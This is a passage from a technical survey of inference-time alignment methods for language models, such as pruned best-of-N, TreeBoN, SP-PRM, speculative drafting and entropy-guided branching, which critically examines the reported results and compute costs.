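Pruning at random does only slightly worse than best-of-16. The search matches best-of-16 if 4 of the 12 responses it keeps are sound, one more than expected by chance. Scoring takes little extra compute, because the reward model processes 8,400 tokens instead of 8,000. A fairly poor scorer can therefore be good enough, as long as it does better than chance.

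### Why openings are hard to score

Reward models learn from complete responses, so they tend to score an opening as if it were the whole answer. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tracked the reward sentence by sentence as a model explained how to estimate a variance. The sentence "you can use the following formula:" lowered the score by 6.13 points, presumably because the formula had not appeared yet. Adding up the changes gives a score of about 0.1 at the colon and 10.2 at the end, so a search that pruned at the colon could have discarded a high-scoring response.

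Qiu and colleagues also took responses of up to 192 tokens to a single prompt, plotted the reward for the first third of each against its final reward, and found barely any correlation. Cutting each response at the end of a complete unit of meaning, instead of at exactly one third, helped only slightly.

Sun, Haider and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a similar plot in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024). They generated 1,000 responses to one prompt, scored them at token 256 and found that these scores correlated substantially with the final rewards. Both plots may be right, since the papers used different reward models and 256 tokens reveal much more about a response than the 64 or fewer that Qiu and colleagues used.

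A broader test suggests that the score of a response's opening only weakly predicts which response people prefer. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from a public dataset of human preferences and cut both responses in each pair to the same length. Ordinary reward models scored the opening of the preferred response higher 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%.

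### Two early methods

Speculative Rejection, the method of Sun and colleagues, starts with many more responses than the graphics processor could hold at full length. This is possible because an unfinished response takes up memory in proportion to its length. A processor with room for 120 complete responses can hold far more short openings, so Best-of-120 leaves most of the memory empty at the start. Whenever memory is about to run out, the reward model scores all the unfinished responses and the method drops the lowest-scoring ones, removing a fixed share called the *rejection rate*.

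Suppose the search starts with 1,920 responses and the rejection rate is one half. Memory fills when the responses reach a sixteenth of their full length, and the search drops 960 of them. It drops 480 more at an eighth of the length, 240 at a quarter and 120 at half, and then finishes the last 120. Altogether it generates as many tokens as 360 complete responses, less than a fifth of what best-of-1,920 would need. A higher rejection rate makes the search faster but lowers the final reward.

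With Llama-3-8B, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors, or 1,920 to 3,840 responses, to match the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one processor. This comparison measures hardware rather than tokens, and part of the difference comes from software. Best-of-N ran on a standard library function, while Speculative Rejection had its own efficient inference system. In a related test with Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection took less than half as much processor time as best-of-120. Pruning alone can hardly explain that speedup, and Sun and colleagues attribute part of it to an inefficiency in the library.

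The quality results are also hard to attribute to pruning. GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from Speculative Rejection and best-of-3,840 with answers from best-of-120. After correction for length, Speculative Rejection won 70.0% of its comparisons on average and best-of-3,840 won 63.0%. On Llama-3-8B the gap was 20 points. A method designed to imitate a large best-of-N search shouldn't beat one by this much, so the two systems may have differed in some way other than pruning.

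Sun and colleagues also mention a saving of 85.5% of tokens, but they calculated it in hindsight. It assumes that the search stops every response scoring below the eventual winner at token 256, and a real search can't identify the winner at that point.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) introduced CARDS, a method that prunes short segments instead of whole responses. CARDS ends a segment when the base model becomes very uncertain about the next token. The reward model then scores the text so far, and CARDS either keeps the segment or samples a replacement. The method assumes that a high-scoring beginning leads to a high-scoring response.

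The CARDS researchers evaluated answers by asking GPT-4 and Claude 3 to rate them from 1 to 10 and not to penalize an answer cut off by a length limit. The same instruction would make pruning easier, but an operator can't give it to an ordinary reward model.

### TreeBoN

TreeBoN, which later appeared in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, combines pruning with branching. In its default form, with a limit of 192 tokens, it works as follows:

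1. Generate 128 openings of 48 tokens.
2. Score them and keep the best 32.
3. Generate four different continuations of each, 48 tokens long, which makes 128 partial responses again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the responses reach 192 tokens.
5. Return the complete response with the highest reward.

TreeBoN generates 128 segments at each of four stages, which adds up to the same number of tokens as best-of-128. It replaces the continuations of weak openings with extra continuations of strong ones, so it saves compute only if the operator can start with fewer openings. The segments are all the same length, so TreeBoN sometimes branches where there is little reason to.

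Because ordinary reward scores did so badly on openings, Qiu and colleagues score partial responses with a model that has already had DPO training. They compare the probability it gives each token with the probability under the same model before that training:

$$s(y_{1:K}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model before DPO. The weight $w_k$ falls roughly as $1/k$, so early tokens count most. A token raises the score if preference training made it more probable.

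The theory of DPO explains why this should work on unfinished text. Let $V$ measure how good the continuations of a text are likely to be. For an ideally trained model, each token's log-ratio is proportional to the change in $V$ that the token causes. If $V$ is 2.0 for the prompt, 2.6 after one token and 2.3 after two, the changes are 0.6 and −0.3, and their sum is the total change of 0.3. All responses to a prompt start from the same $V$, so the unweighted sum ranks partial responses by their current $V$. This argument doesn't hold for the weighted sum, because the weighted changes no longer add up to the total change. The weights also made little difference in practice. On 384-token responses, TreeBoN beat best-of-128 in 62.1% of comparisons with the weights and 61.5% without them, with a standard error of nearly 3 points.

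The next table separates the effect of the tree from that of the scorer. It shows win rates against best-of-128 on general requests, judged by GPT-4, for four maximum response lengths.

| Method | 192 tokens | 384 | 576 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with an ordinary reward model | 50.5 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| No tree, unweighted DPO score picks the response | 64.9 | 51.3 | 43.1 | 39.3 |
| No tree, weighted DPO score picks the response | 58.5 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
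| TreeBoN | 63.6 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 51.3 |

Pruning with an ordinary reward model gained almost nothing, which supports the finding about openings. But at 192 tokens, the DPO score did just as well without a tree, so the gain there probably came from changing how responses were scored. The tree made a clear difference only at 384 tokens. With another DPO model as the scorer, TreeBoN beat both versions without a tree at every length, though usually by only a few points.

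The largest reported saving comes from a version that starts with 8 openings and uses 6.3% of the compute of best-of-128. It won 54.5% of comparisons against best-of-128, so the two were about equally good. However, it won only 56.4% against best-of-8. As judged by GPT-4, the extra 120 samples apparently improved best-of-N very little, so a plain search with far fewer samples might have saved nearly as much compute.

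Qiu and colleagues also compared the three pruning methods with best-of-16, using about the same number of tokens. At 192 tokens, TreeBoN won 63.2% of comparisons, CARDS 51.0% and an early version of Speculative Rejection 49.7%. At 384 tokens, the figures were 55.2%, 49.7% and 48.8%. This was a weak test of Speculative Rejection, which started only 19 responses and dropped 30% of them. By the formula for the expected maximum, even a perfect scorer could have raised the gain only from $1.77\sigma$ to $1.84\sigma$.

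| Method | When it scores | What it discards | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative Rejection | When memory is nearly full | A fixed share of the responses | One processor for a reward that takes best-of-N 16 to 32 |
| CARDS | Where the base model is very uncertain | The latest segment, which it samples again | About as many tokens as 16 full responses, as measured by Qiu and colleagues |
| TreeBoN | After each quarter of the maximum length | Three-quarters of the partial responses, replaced by branches of the rest | 6.3% of best-of-128 for about equal quality |

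TreeBoN also needs a suitable DPO model, and Qiu and colleagues warn that its scores are comparable only between responses of the same length. An operator who already has such a model might prefer to generate responses with it directly. TreeBoN won 55% to 58% of comparisons against beam search with a DPO model, but the beam search ranked texts by probability, not reward.

### Training a reward model on openings

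Another solution is to train the reward model on unfinished text. Xie and colleagues (ACL 2025) start from a rule they call *score consistency*. If one complete response scores at least as high as another, then each of its openings should score at least as high as the other's opening of the same length. They prove that a reward model with this property would lead a step-by-step search to the highest-scoring response.

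No reward model can satisfy the rule on real text and still be useful. Suppose one opening can lead to either the best response or the worst, and a second opening leads to an average one. The rule then requires each opening to score at least as high as the other, so they must tie. At best, a reward model can learn which openings usually lead to good responses.

The training method, SP-PRM, works as follows:

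1. Take a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and cut both at the same randomly chosen length.
2. Label the opening of the preferred response as the better one.
3. Score both openings with a second, usually stronger reward model. Discard the pair if that model disagrees with the label.
4. Give more weight to the pairs on which the second model is most confident.
5. Train on the remaining pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

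Step 3 is included because a better response sometimes has a worse opening. Step 4 weights each pair by one divided by the entropy of the second model's predicted preference, which measures that model's uncertainty. A pair whose scores differ by 3 points gets a weight of about 5.2, compared with about 1.5 for a difference of half a point.

After training, agreement at 50 tokens rose from about 60% to 65%. The table shows how this affected dialogue with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each figure is the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged better than or tied with the base model's ordinary responses.

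| Search method | Original reward model | Trained on openings, without steps 3 and 4 | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 52.7 | 47.7 | 55.3 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 66.0 | 62.0 | 70.3 |
| CARDS | 65.7 | 64.3 | 67.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 71.3 |
| Best-of-64 | 70.3 | 66.0 | 75.0 |

Simply cutting responses short and keeping their labels made every search worse. The full method helped every search, including best-of-N, which never scores partial responses. Some of the improvement must therefore come from better scoring of complete responses.

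On grade-school math problems, SP-PRM raised the accuracy of beam search from 57.5% to 61.0% with a 1-billion-parameter model and from 65.5% to 68.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model. On AdvBench's harmful requests, Xie and colleagues claim a 20% reduction in successful attacks compared with the base methods, but their results show reductions of 3 to 8% for each search method. These experiments measured only response quality. A better scorer would let an operator prune more heavily, but how much compute that would save remains untested.

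### Making candidates cheaper

Pruning reduces the amount of text generated for losing responses. An operator can also reduce the computation for all of the text by generating it with a small *draft model*. In the opening example, best-of-16 generates 8,000 tokens, which takes about 128 trillion operations with an 8-billion-parameter base model. Pruning to 2,600 tokens lowers this to about 42 trillion, while generating all 8,000 tokens with a 1-billion-parameter draft model lowers it to 16 trillion. However, the draft model probably writes good responses less often. If its chance of a good response is an eighth of the base model's, the search needs about eight times as many samples, which brings the total back to about 128 trillion operations.

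Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, therefore have the base model check the drafts. Their method, GSI, solves mathematical and scientific problems one reasoning step at a time:

1. The draft model writes $n$ versions of the next step.
2. A process reward model, which learns to judge individual steps, scores each version from 0 to 1. The base model computes how probable it finds each one.
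3. GSI adjusts the scores and draws one version at random, favouring high adjusted scores.
4. If that version's adjusted score is at least 0.5, GSI keeps it. Otherwise the base model writes $n$ versions of its own, and GSI draws one of those according to reward.

The adjusted score is

$$\tilde r = r + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{draft}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ has the same meaning as in the KL-regularized objective. (Geuter and colleagues write its inverse, which they set to 20, so $\beta$ is 0.05 here.) With this adjustment, $\pi_{\text{draft}} \exp(\tilde r/\beta)$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. Samples from the draft model can therefore approximate $\pi^*$ for the base model if there are enough of them. Checking a draft is also faster than writing it, because the base model can process all of its tokens at once.

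GSI took 1.21 seconds per step when a 1.7-billion-parameter model generated 16 drafts per step for a 14-billion-parameter base model, compared with 1.82 seconds for the base model alone. It kept a draft 91.5% of the time. The time per step fell by about a third, but the solutions had more steps, so the time per problem fell by about 26%. The largest reduction in time per problem was 28%, with 4 drafts per step.

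At each step, GSI generates and scores all 16 drafts, even though it uses at most one. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) reduces the scoring. It adds a random number from an exponential distribution to each candidate's score and chooses the highest total. If no score can exceed a known limit, the search can accept a candidate as soon as its total reaches that limit, without changing the probabilities of the possible outputs. A candidate that scores 0.7 below the limit has a 50% chance of reaching it, and one that scores 3 below has a 5% chance. ExpGSI, which combines this method with GSI, scores one batch of drafts and skips the rest if any draft in that batch reaches the limit. To guarantee a limit, Liu and colleagues cap the adjustment for the base model's probability, which slightly changes the distribution that GSI aims for.

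The methods were tested on three sets of mathematics and science problems, with 16 candidates per step. Computation is measured in trillions of operations per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5: accuracy | Computation | Seconds per step | Qwen3: accuracy | Computation | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model alone | 58.1% | 1,182 | 1.05 | 54.8% | 2,183 | 0.71 |
| Base model alone | 62.5% | 1,258 | 1.84 | 65.9% | 2,565 | 1.34 |
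| GSI | 60.1% | 1,627 | 1.71 | 61.0% | 5,769 | 1.50 |
| ExpGSI | 59.7% | 999 | 1.40 | 61.8% | 3,169 | 1.05 |

ExpGSI was about as accurate as GSI but used 39% less computation and 18% less time per step with the Qwen2.5 models, and 45% less computation and 30% less time per step with the Qwen3 models. But the base model alone was more accurate than either method, and with Qwen3 it used less computation than both. GSI was also slower per step than the Qwen3 base model in this test, although Geuter and colleagues had found GSI much faster with the same pair of models.

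The draft model alone needed almost as much computation as the base model alone. Most of the computation must go to the 7-billion-parameter reward model, probably because it rereads the whole solution for every candidate, and a smaller draft model can't reduce that computation. ExpGSI is still attractive to operators who care mainly about waiting time, since it took 22 to 24% less time per step than the base model. These results come from problems with clearly separated steps and a reward model trained to judge them, both of which open-ended prose usually lacks.

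### Responses that start badly and end well

The agreement rates that Xie and colleagues measured give a rough idea of how often pruning discards the response that would have won. If opening and final scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, they rank a random pair of responses the same way with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. An agreement of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, and 65% to 0.45. The table shows the approximate chance that the best of 16 responses survives a single round of pruning.

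| Agreement between opening and final scores | Keep 8 of 16 | Keep 4 of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 72% | 45% |
| 65% | 81% | 56% |

Losing the best response often does little harm, because the second-best of 16 scores only about $0.48\sigma$ lower on average and the saved tokens can be used to start more responses. Random errors of this kind are a reasonable tradeoff for a search that uses less compute.

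Systematic errors are worse, because extra samples don't correct them. If a reward model gives a low score to every text that stops just before a formula, the search may discard all the responses that explain the formula well. It may also discard an answer that states a common misconception first in order to correct it. Sun and colleagues give "Hackers usually begin the process by identifying..." as a harmful opening for a response to a request for help with bank theft. The same words could begin good advice if the question were about protecting an account.

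One of TreeBoN's examples may show this kind of mistake. A user asked whether unicorns were easily caught in medieval times. The scorer favoured openings that said unicorns never existed and gave low scores to one that began, "Unicorns were believed to be easily caught". The low-scoring response went on to describe the legend of the maiden who lures the unicorn, and then called it a myth. One of the favoured responses claimed that medieval people thought the aurochs, a kind of wild cattle, was a unicorn. The low-scoring response was arguably better for a reader interested in medieval beliefs.

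GSI can also reject good text. Geuter and colleagues show a correct step that it rejected because the base model tended to word such steps differently. If a step has 50 tokens and the base model gives each one a probability 20% lower than the draft model does, the adjustment is about −0.56, which lowers a reward of 0.95 to 0.39, below the threshold. The mistake adds time, but the base model then writes the step again, whereas a pruned response is lost permanently.

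An operator can reduce these losses by scoring later, by cutting at the end of a paragraph, or by stopping a response only after two low scores in a row. Each precaution gives up some of the savings. To see whether they are needed, the operator can run best-of-N in full on a few hundred typical prompts and check how often pruning would have discarded the response with the highest final score. Sun and colleagues expect the link between early and final scores to vary from prompt to prompt, so a good average could hide a type of request for which pruning nearly always removes the best answer.

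## Choosing where in a response to branch

A search needs a rule for where to try alternatives, as well as one for which partial responses to stop (pruning). TreeBoN branches after every 48 tokens, wherever that falls in the text, and ARGS compares alternatives at every token.

Comparing alternatives at every token wastes compute because the preceding text nearly determines most tokens. In a summary of a lease, "The tenant must pay rent on the first day of the" almost has to continue with "month", but ARGS would still score ten possible next tokens. Over a 500-token response, it scores 5,000 options, and if only 100 positions leave a real choice, 4,000 of those scores are wasted. A search that keeps every branch wastes even more. Branching two ways at each of ten consecutive tokens produces 1,024 texts, but if only three of those positions leave a real choice, eight texts cover everything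 worth comparing.

### Measuring uncertainty with entropy

*Entropy* measures how undecided the base model is about the next token. If $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v.$$

Suppose that only four tokens are possible. After "first day of the", their probabilities might be 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives an entropy $H$ of 0.17. At the start of a new sentence they might be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 1.28. The number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy is $e^H$, about 1.2 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. Calculating entropy takes almost no extra compute, because the base model already calculates these probabilities to sample.

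Entropy doesn't measure how much a choice matters. Suppose the base model is summarizing a lease. If it is equally likely to write that the lease "begins" or "starts" in May, the entropy is 0.69, but either word will do. If it calls the deposit "refundable" with probability 0.95 and "forfeited" with probability 0.05, the entropy is only 0.20, although one of the two words makes the summary wrong. Entropy is therefore a heuristic for where a search will help, and experiments are needed to test how well it works.

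### Steering only the uncertain tokens

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, present a method called SIA (Sparse Inference-time Alignment) that intervenes only where entropy is high. At each position, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the entropy of the next-token probabilities.
2. If the entropy doesn't exceed a threshold, sample the next token as usual.
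3. Otherwise, append each of the ten most probable tokens in turn. A value model, which estimates how well a partial response will turn out, gives each of the ten texts a score $V$.
4. Multiply each token's probability by $\exp(\beta V)$, rescale the results to sum to one, and sample from them.

Here a large $\beta$ weights reward heavily, the opposite of its role in the KL-regularized objective. SIA compares ten branches and continues with only one.

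The value model is usually as large as the base model, and Hu and colleagues trained it on about 117,000 responses. The standard method trains the model to predict the final reward at every point in a response, so its predictions become nearly uniform after the first few tokens. The new method requires only that the *average* prediction over the response match the final reward, so the predictions can rise and fall. These changes could be meaningless, since many patterns have the same average. To check, the researchers inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple" into responses. When the phrase appeared at least a quarter of the way in, the new value model scored it 2.9 to 4.8 standard deviations below the surrounding text, compared with 1.2 to 2.0 for a model trained the standard way. At the very beginning of a response, the standard model reacted more strongly.

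In most tests, the best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. An entropy threshold near 1.0 worked well across models and tasks, but more tokens exceeded it on harmful requests, where the base model was less certain. This threshold excludes any choice between only two tokens, because even a fifty-fifty split has an entropy of 0.69.

The table shows average scores from GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 10, for 100 harmful and 100 general requests.

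| Base model | Requests | Ordinary response | Every token steered | SIA | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | General | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmful | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

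Leaving the other tokens unsteered made responses to harmful requests only a little worse and slightly improved the answers to general ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that steering every token lets errors in the value model override good choices by the base model. With SIA, the Qwen models matched or outperformed their instruction-tuned versions, but Llama stayed well behind its own. Llama's base model often repeats itself or copies the prompt, and the researchers think this explains the remaining gap.

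Steering about 20% of tokens with SIA roughly matched best-of-8. Hu and colleagues calculate a fourfold saving in compute by counting two value-model passes per token for SIA and eight base-model passes for best-of-8. This omits SIA's base-model pass and the scoring of the eight responses. If the value model is as large as the base model, including both brings the totals to 3 and 16 passes per token, so the saving could be larger. However, best-of-8 sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, while SIA sampled from 10. With a weak base model, the additional tokens probably made the average best-of-8 candidate worse.

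SIA can also be used with best-of-N. The base model writes each candidate with SIA, so the search needs fewer candidates to reach the same quality. The researchers matched the two methods for quality, then measured their time and memory use on one H200 graphics processor.

| Base model | Time, best-of-N | Time, with SIA | Memory, best-of-N | Memory, with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.5 s | 10.7 s | 4.2 GB | 8.9 GB |
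| Qwen3-4B | 85.4 s | 9.1 s | 8.6 GB | 19.7 GB |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.5 s | 2.7 s | 7.0 GB | 14.6 GB |

Memory use roughly doubled because the processor had to hold the value model too. Time fell by a factor of 5.5 to 18.9, although the number of model passes fell only by a factor of 3 to 6. The test used a batch size of 1, so best-of-N may have generated its candidates one after another. If so, generating them in parallel would make the difference in waiting time much smaller.

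### Entropy in a tree search

SIA uses entropy to decide whether to compare alternatives at all. W2S-AlignTree, the tree search that Ding and colleagues tested against best-of-16 and beam search, uses it to decide which branch to visit next. The search follows the branch with the highest value of

$$R(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s_p)}}{1+N(s)}\,\big(1+w\,H(s)\big).$$

$R(s)$ is the best score found so far below node $s$, and $P(s)$ is the base model's probability for the branch that leads there. The visit counts $N$ and the constant $c$ play the same role as in UCT. The last factor is new and uses $H(s)$, the entropy of the base model's predictions at the node, with $w$ setting how much the entropy counts.

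Suppose $c = 1$, $w = 0.4$, and the parent has 16 visits. Two branches each have 3 visits and a probability of 0.3, so without entropy both get a bonus of 0.30. If their entropies are 0.17 and 1.28, as in the earlier example, the bonuses become 0.32 and 0.45. The search will try the higher-entropy branch first unless the other branch's score is at least 0.13 higher.

The scores come from comparing the log-probabilities of two small models, one aligned and one not. If the aligned model gives the word "wonderful" a probability of 0.10 and the unaligned one gives it 0.04, the word adds $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92, to the score. The large base model generates all the text, so the small models only have to score how well it matches human preferences. For film reviews and summaries, Ding and colleagues used two versions of GPT-2, one trained with DPO. For instruction-following, they used the 1-billion-parameter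 Llama 3.2 with and without instruction tuning.

A weak guide can make a strong model worse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 1.45 to 1.14 according to one reward model, and from 1.12 to 1.04 according to another, when a pair of 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models guided it.

The entropy factor made a modest difference. Without it, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 4.80 to 4.57 on film reviews and from 2.18 to 2.12 on summaries. The variant without entropy may also have passed scores up the tree differently, so these differences might not come from entropy alone. Adding $P(s)$ to the rule helped Llama more, by 0.68 points on film reviews and 0.49 on summaries.

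The entropy factor also doesn't reduce the number of branches. Each expansion creates several branches that start with different tokens, even where the base model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. The search rarely visits the improbable branches because their $P(s)$ is small, but the small models have already scored them.

### Inserting a token with a reward gradient

SIA and W2S-AlignTree can only choose among tokens that the base model considers likely. Lin and Zhang, whose comparison cast doubt on SEA, propose a method called GGRO (Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization) that can insert a token from anywhere in the vocabulary:

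1. The base model generates text until the entropy exceeds a threshold.
2. The gradient of the reward model gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how using it at this position would change the reward. GGRO inserts the token with the best estimate, called a *nudging token*.
3. The base model continues from there to the next high-entropy position, which completes a segment.
4. GGRO repeats steps 2 and 3 up to a fixed number of times for the same segment, each time using the latest version to calculate a new gradient. The reward model then picks the best version.

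(The published formula has a minus sign before the reward gradient, which would favour tokens that lower the reward, so it is probably a mistake.)

One gradient calculation covers the whole vocabulary, whereas SIA scores its ten tokens separately. But the gradient predicts the effect of a small change, and replacing a token is a large one. Lin and Zhang found these gradients noisy, and sampling tokens from them made the text unstable, so GGRO always takes the top token. SEA uses the same kind of gradient to change every position in a response, while GGRO changes only a few and leaves the rest to the base model, which should preserve fluency.

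Nudging tokens could be most useful in a prefilling attack, where every candidate begins with the same harmful opening. In one example, GGRO turned such a response into a refusal, but best-of-64 did not. Lin and Zhang report that GGRO generally matched or beat other methods, and that its gains were especially large under these attacks and larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 3-billion-parameter one. GGRO did not beat best-of-64 at answering harmless requests that look dangerous; best-of-64 refused only 0.4% of them.

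### Spending more samples on the opening

A simpler approach is to ignore entropy and assume that the first part of a response matters most. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* introduces AdaSearch, which divides a response into blocks and samples more candidates for the early ones. For each block, the base model writes several versions, a reward model scores them, and the search keeps the highest-scoring one before moving to the next block.

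In the main tests, a response had four blocks of 32 tokens. The three main schedules each generate 120 blocks:

| Schedule | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Uniform | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Growth | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

Every schedule uses 3,840 tokens, the same as best-of-30 with 128-token responses. The decay schedule halves the number of candidates after each block. In a smaller test of other rates, multiplying the number of candidates by 0.4 to 0.6 after each block worked best.

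The researchers tested eight models on 300 prompts from each of four datasets. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with an ordinary response from the same model. The table gives the average win rate across the eight models, calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Best-of-30 | Growth | Uniform | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (judged on harmlessness) | 70.5 | 72.0 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| HarmfulQA (judged on harmlessness) | 79.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
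| Positive film reviews | 80.8 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 87.2 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 55.1 | 56.6 | 62.8 | 67.9 |

The decay schedule did best on every dataset, but most of its advantage over best-of-30 comes from choosing block by block. Uniform sampling gained 4 to 8 points over best-of-30, and the decay schedule added another 2 to 5. For Mistral-7B on math, uniform sampling accounts for about 21 of the more than 23 points the paper reports as its gain.

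The math figures are also hard to interpret. If they are win rates against ordinary responses, Pythia's 20% with the decay schedule means that search usually made its answers worse. The paper attributes the low figures to the models' limited reasoning ability, which would make sense only if the figures measured accuracy.

On harmlessness, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with AdaSearch also beat Llama-405B in 71% to 85% of comparisons. The judge ignored helpfulness in these comparisons, so a plain refusal could beat a useful answer. The result doesn't show that AdaSearch makes a small model as good as a large one overall.

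The explanation for the decay schedule is that reward scores vary most between candidates for the first block. On 50 prompts, their variance fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. A rough way to estimate the effect is to assume that each block adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the reward, with standard deviations of 1, 0.73, 0.6 and 0.5 (the third is a guess). The formula for the expected maximum then gives total gains of 5.8 for the uniform schedule, 5.6 for decay and 5.1 for growth.

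This explains why growth did worst, but not why decay beat uniform sampling. Going from 30 to 64 candidates in the first block gains little, while cutting the last block from 30 to 8 loses more. Decay may have done better because a good opening improves the later blocks. It takes most of its samples in the first block, where the score is least reliable. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after one block and 0.97 after three.

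AdaBeam applies the same idea to beam search by changing how many partial responses it keeps. If the widths are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the search generates 8 openings, then 4 continuations of each of the 8, 2 of each of the remaining 4, and 1 of each of the last 2. That makes 50 blocks, compared with 52 for a constant width of 4. On HH-RLHF, the decay schedule beat a constant width by 2 to 5 points on all four models tested.

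Other schedules sometimes did better with AdaSearch. On math, growth schedules worked best for DeepSeek-7B and Pythia, and on film reviews, uniform sampling worked best for Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of these differences are a few points, which could be due to chance with 300 prompts. The paper suggests that later tokens might matter more for a plot twist in a story or the final return statement in a program, but it doesn't test either case.

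### Early tokens or uncertain tokens

For harmful requests, the two approaches often choose the same tokens. Hu and colleagues found that high-entropy positions are concentrated near the beginning of the response, where the base model starts either to comply or to refuse. AdaSearch's success on harmlessness therefore supports both approaches equally.

General requests make it easier to tell the effect of entropy from the effect of position, because the high-entropy positions in responses to them were spread more evenly. The same researchers steered Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B at different shares of tokens, chosen by entropy, by position from the start, by attention patterns or at random. Choosing by entropy gave the best results overall. Steering the first tokens was competitive on harmful requests when the share was small, but it soon stopped helping, and on general requests it did worse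 as the share grew. Random steering did poorly throughout, so the choice of tokens mattered as well as the number.

This is the most direct evidence, and it favours entropy. But the test used only two small models, 100 prompts of each kind and responses of at most 256 tokens, and the researchers were promoting an entropy-based method. It was also a harsh test of the early-token idea, because steering stopped after the first few tokens, whereas AdaSearch still samples eight versions of its last block. So a decay schedule could do well on general requests even though steering only the opening does not.

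A fairer test would run the same search twice with the same budget, allocating samples by position in one run and by entropy in the other. It should include long responses, such as programs, that have important decisions near the end. Neither study did this.

Measuring how much the *reward* varies between continuations might work even better. AdaSearch's variance figures do this for whole blocks. The variation would be low for the choice between "begins" and "starts" and could be high for the choice about the deposit. But measuring it requires generating and scoring several continuations first, whereas entropy is available before the base model generates anything.

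The choice between a position schedule and entropy may depend on practical constraints. An operator can set a position schedule in advance, which makes the compute for each query predictable. Choosing branch points by entropy adapts them to the prompt, but it requires the base model's token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide.

### How long each step should be

Wherever a search branches, it also needs a rule for how much text to generate before comparing scores. In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that single tokens and whole responses are both poor choices.

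It is hard to tell which individual tokens contributed to the reward. Suppose a response has 500 tokens that contribute equally and independently to its score. The correlation between one token's contribution and the final score is then $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.04. If the response is instead divided into ten equal segments, the correlation for each segment is about 0.32, which is much easier to detect.

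There are too many possible whole responses to search through. If a response has eight sentences and each could be written ten ways, there are 100 million combinations. A method that rewrites the whole response has to get all eight sentences right at once, and improving one may make another worse. If the sentences could be judged separately, comparing 80 candidate sentences would be enough.

Their method, TMPC, borrows from model predictive control, an engineering technique that plans several steps ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. It finds useful segments after the base model has written complete responses:

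1. Generate a few complete responses.
2. Divide them into segments and score each segment.
3. Store the segments that score above a threshold. When the store is full, better segments replace worse ones.
4. Show the stored segments to the base model and have it write new complete responses that build on them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a few rounds.

What counts as a segment depends on the task. In translation, it is a sentence that matches one in the source. In a long answer, it is a group of related sentences. A program has no such natural divisions, so the unit is a passed test, regardless of where the code responsible for it is.

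For long answers, TMPC generated ten responses, one at the start and three in each of three rounds. GPT-4 preferred the results to those of best-of-20 and of a model trained with DPO. With the same number of model calls, TMPC also matched or outperformed TPO, which turns comparisons between whole responses into written instructions.

The next table gives automatic metric scores for Llama-3.1-8B's translations of Chinese literature. The last column gives the scores after fine-tuning the same model on good translations.

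| Target language | Ordinary response | Best-of-60 | TPO | TMPC | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.4 | 91.0 | 88.8 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| Russian | 86.3 | 84.9 | 92.6 | 91.5 | 89.1 |
| German | 89.0 | 82.7 | 87.7 | 91.7 | 93.5 |

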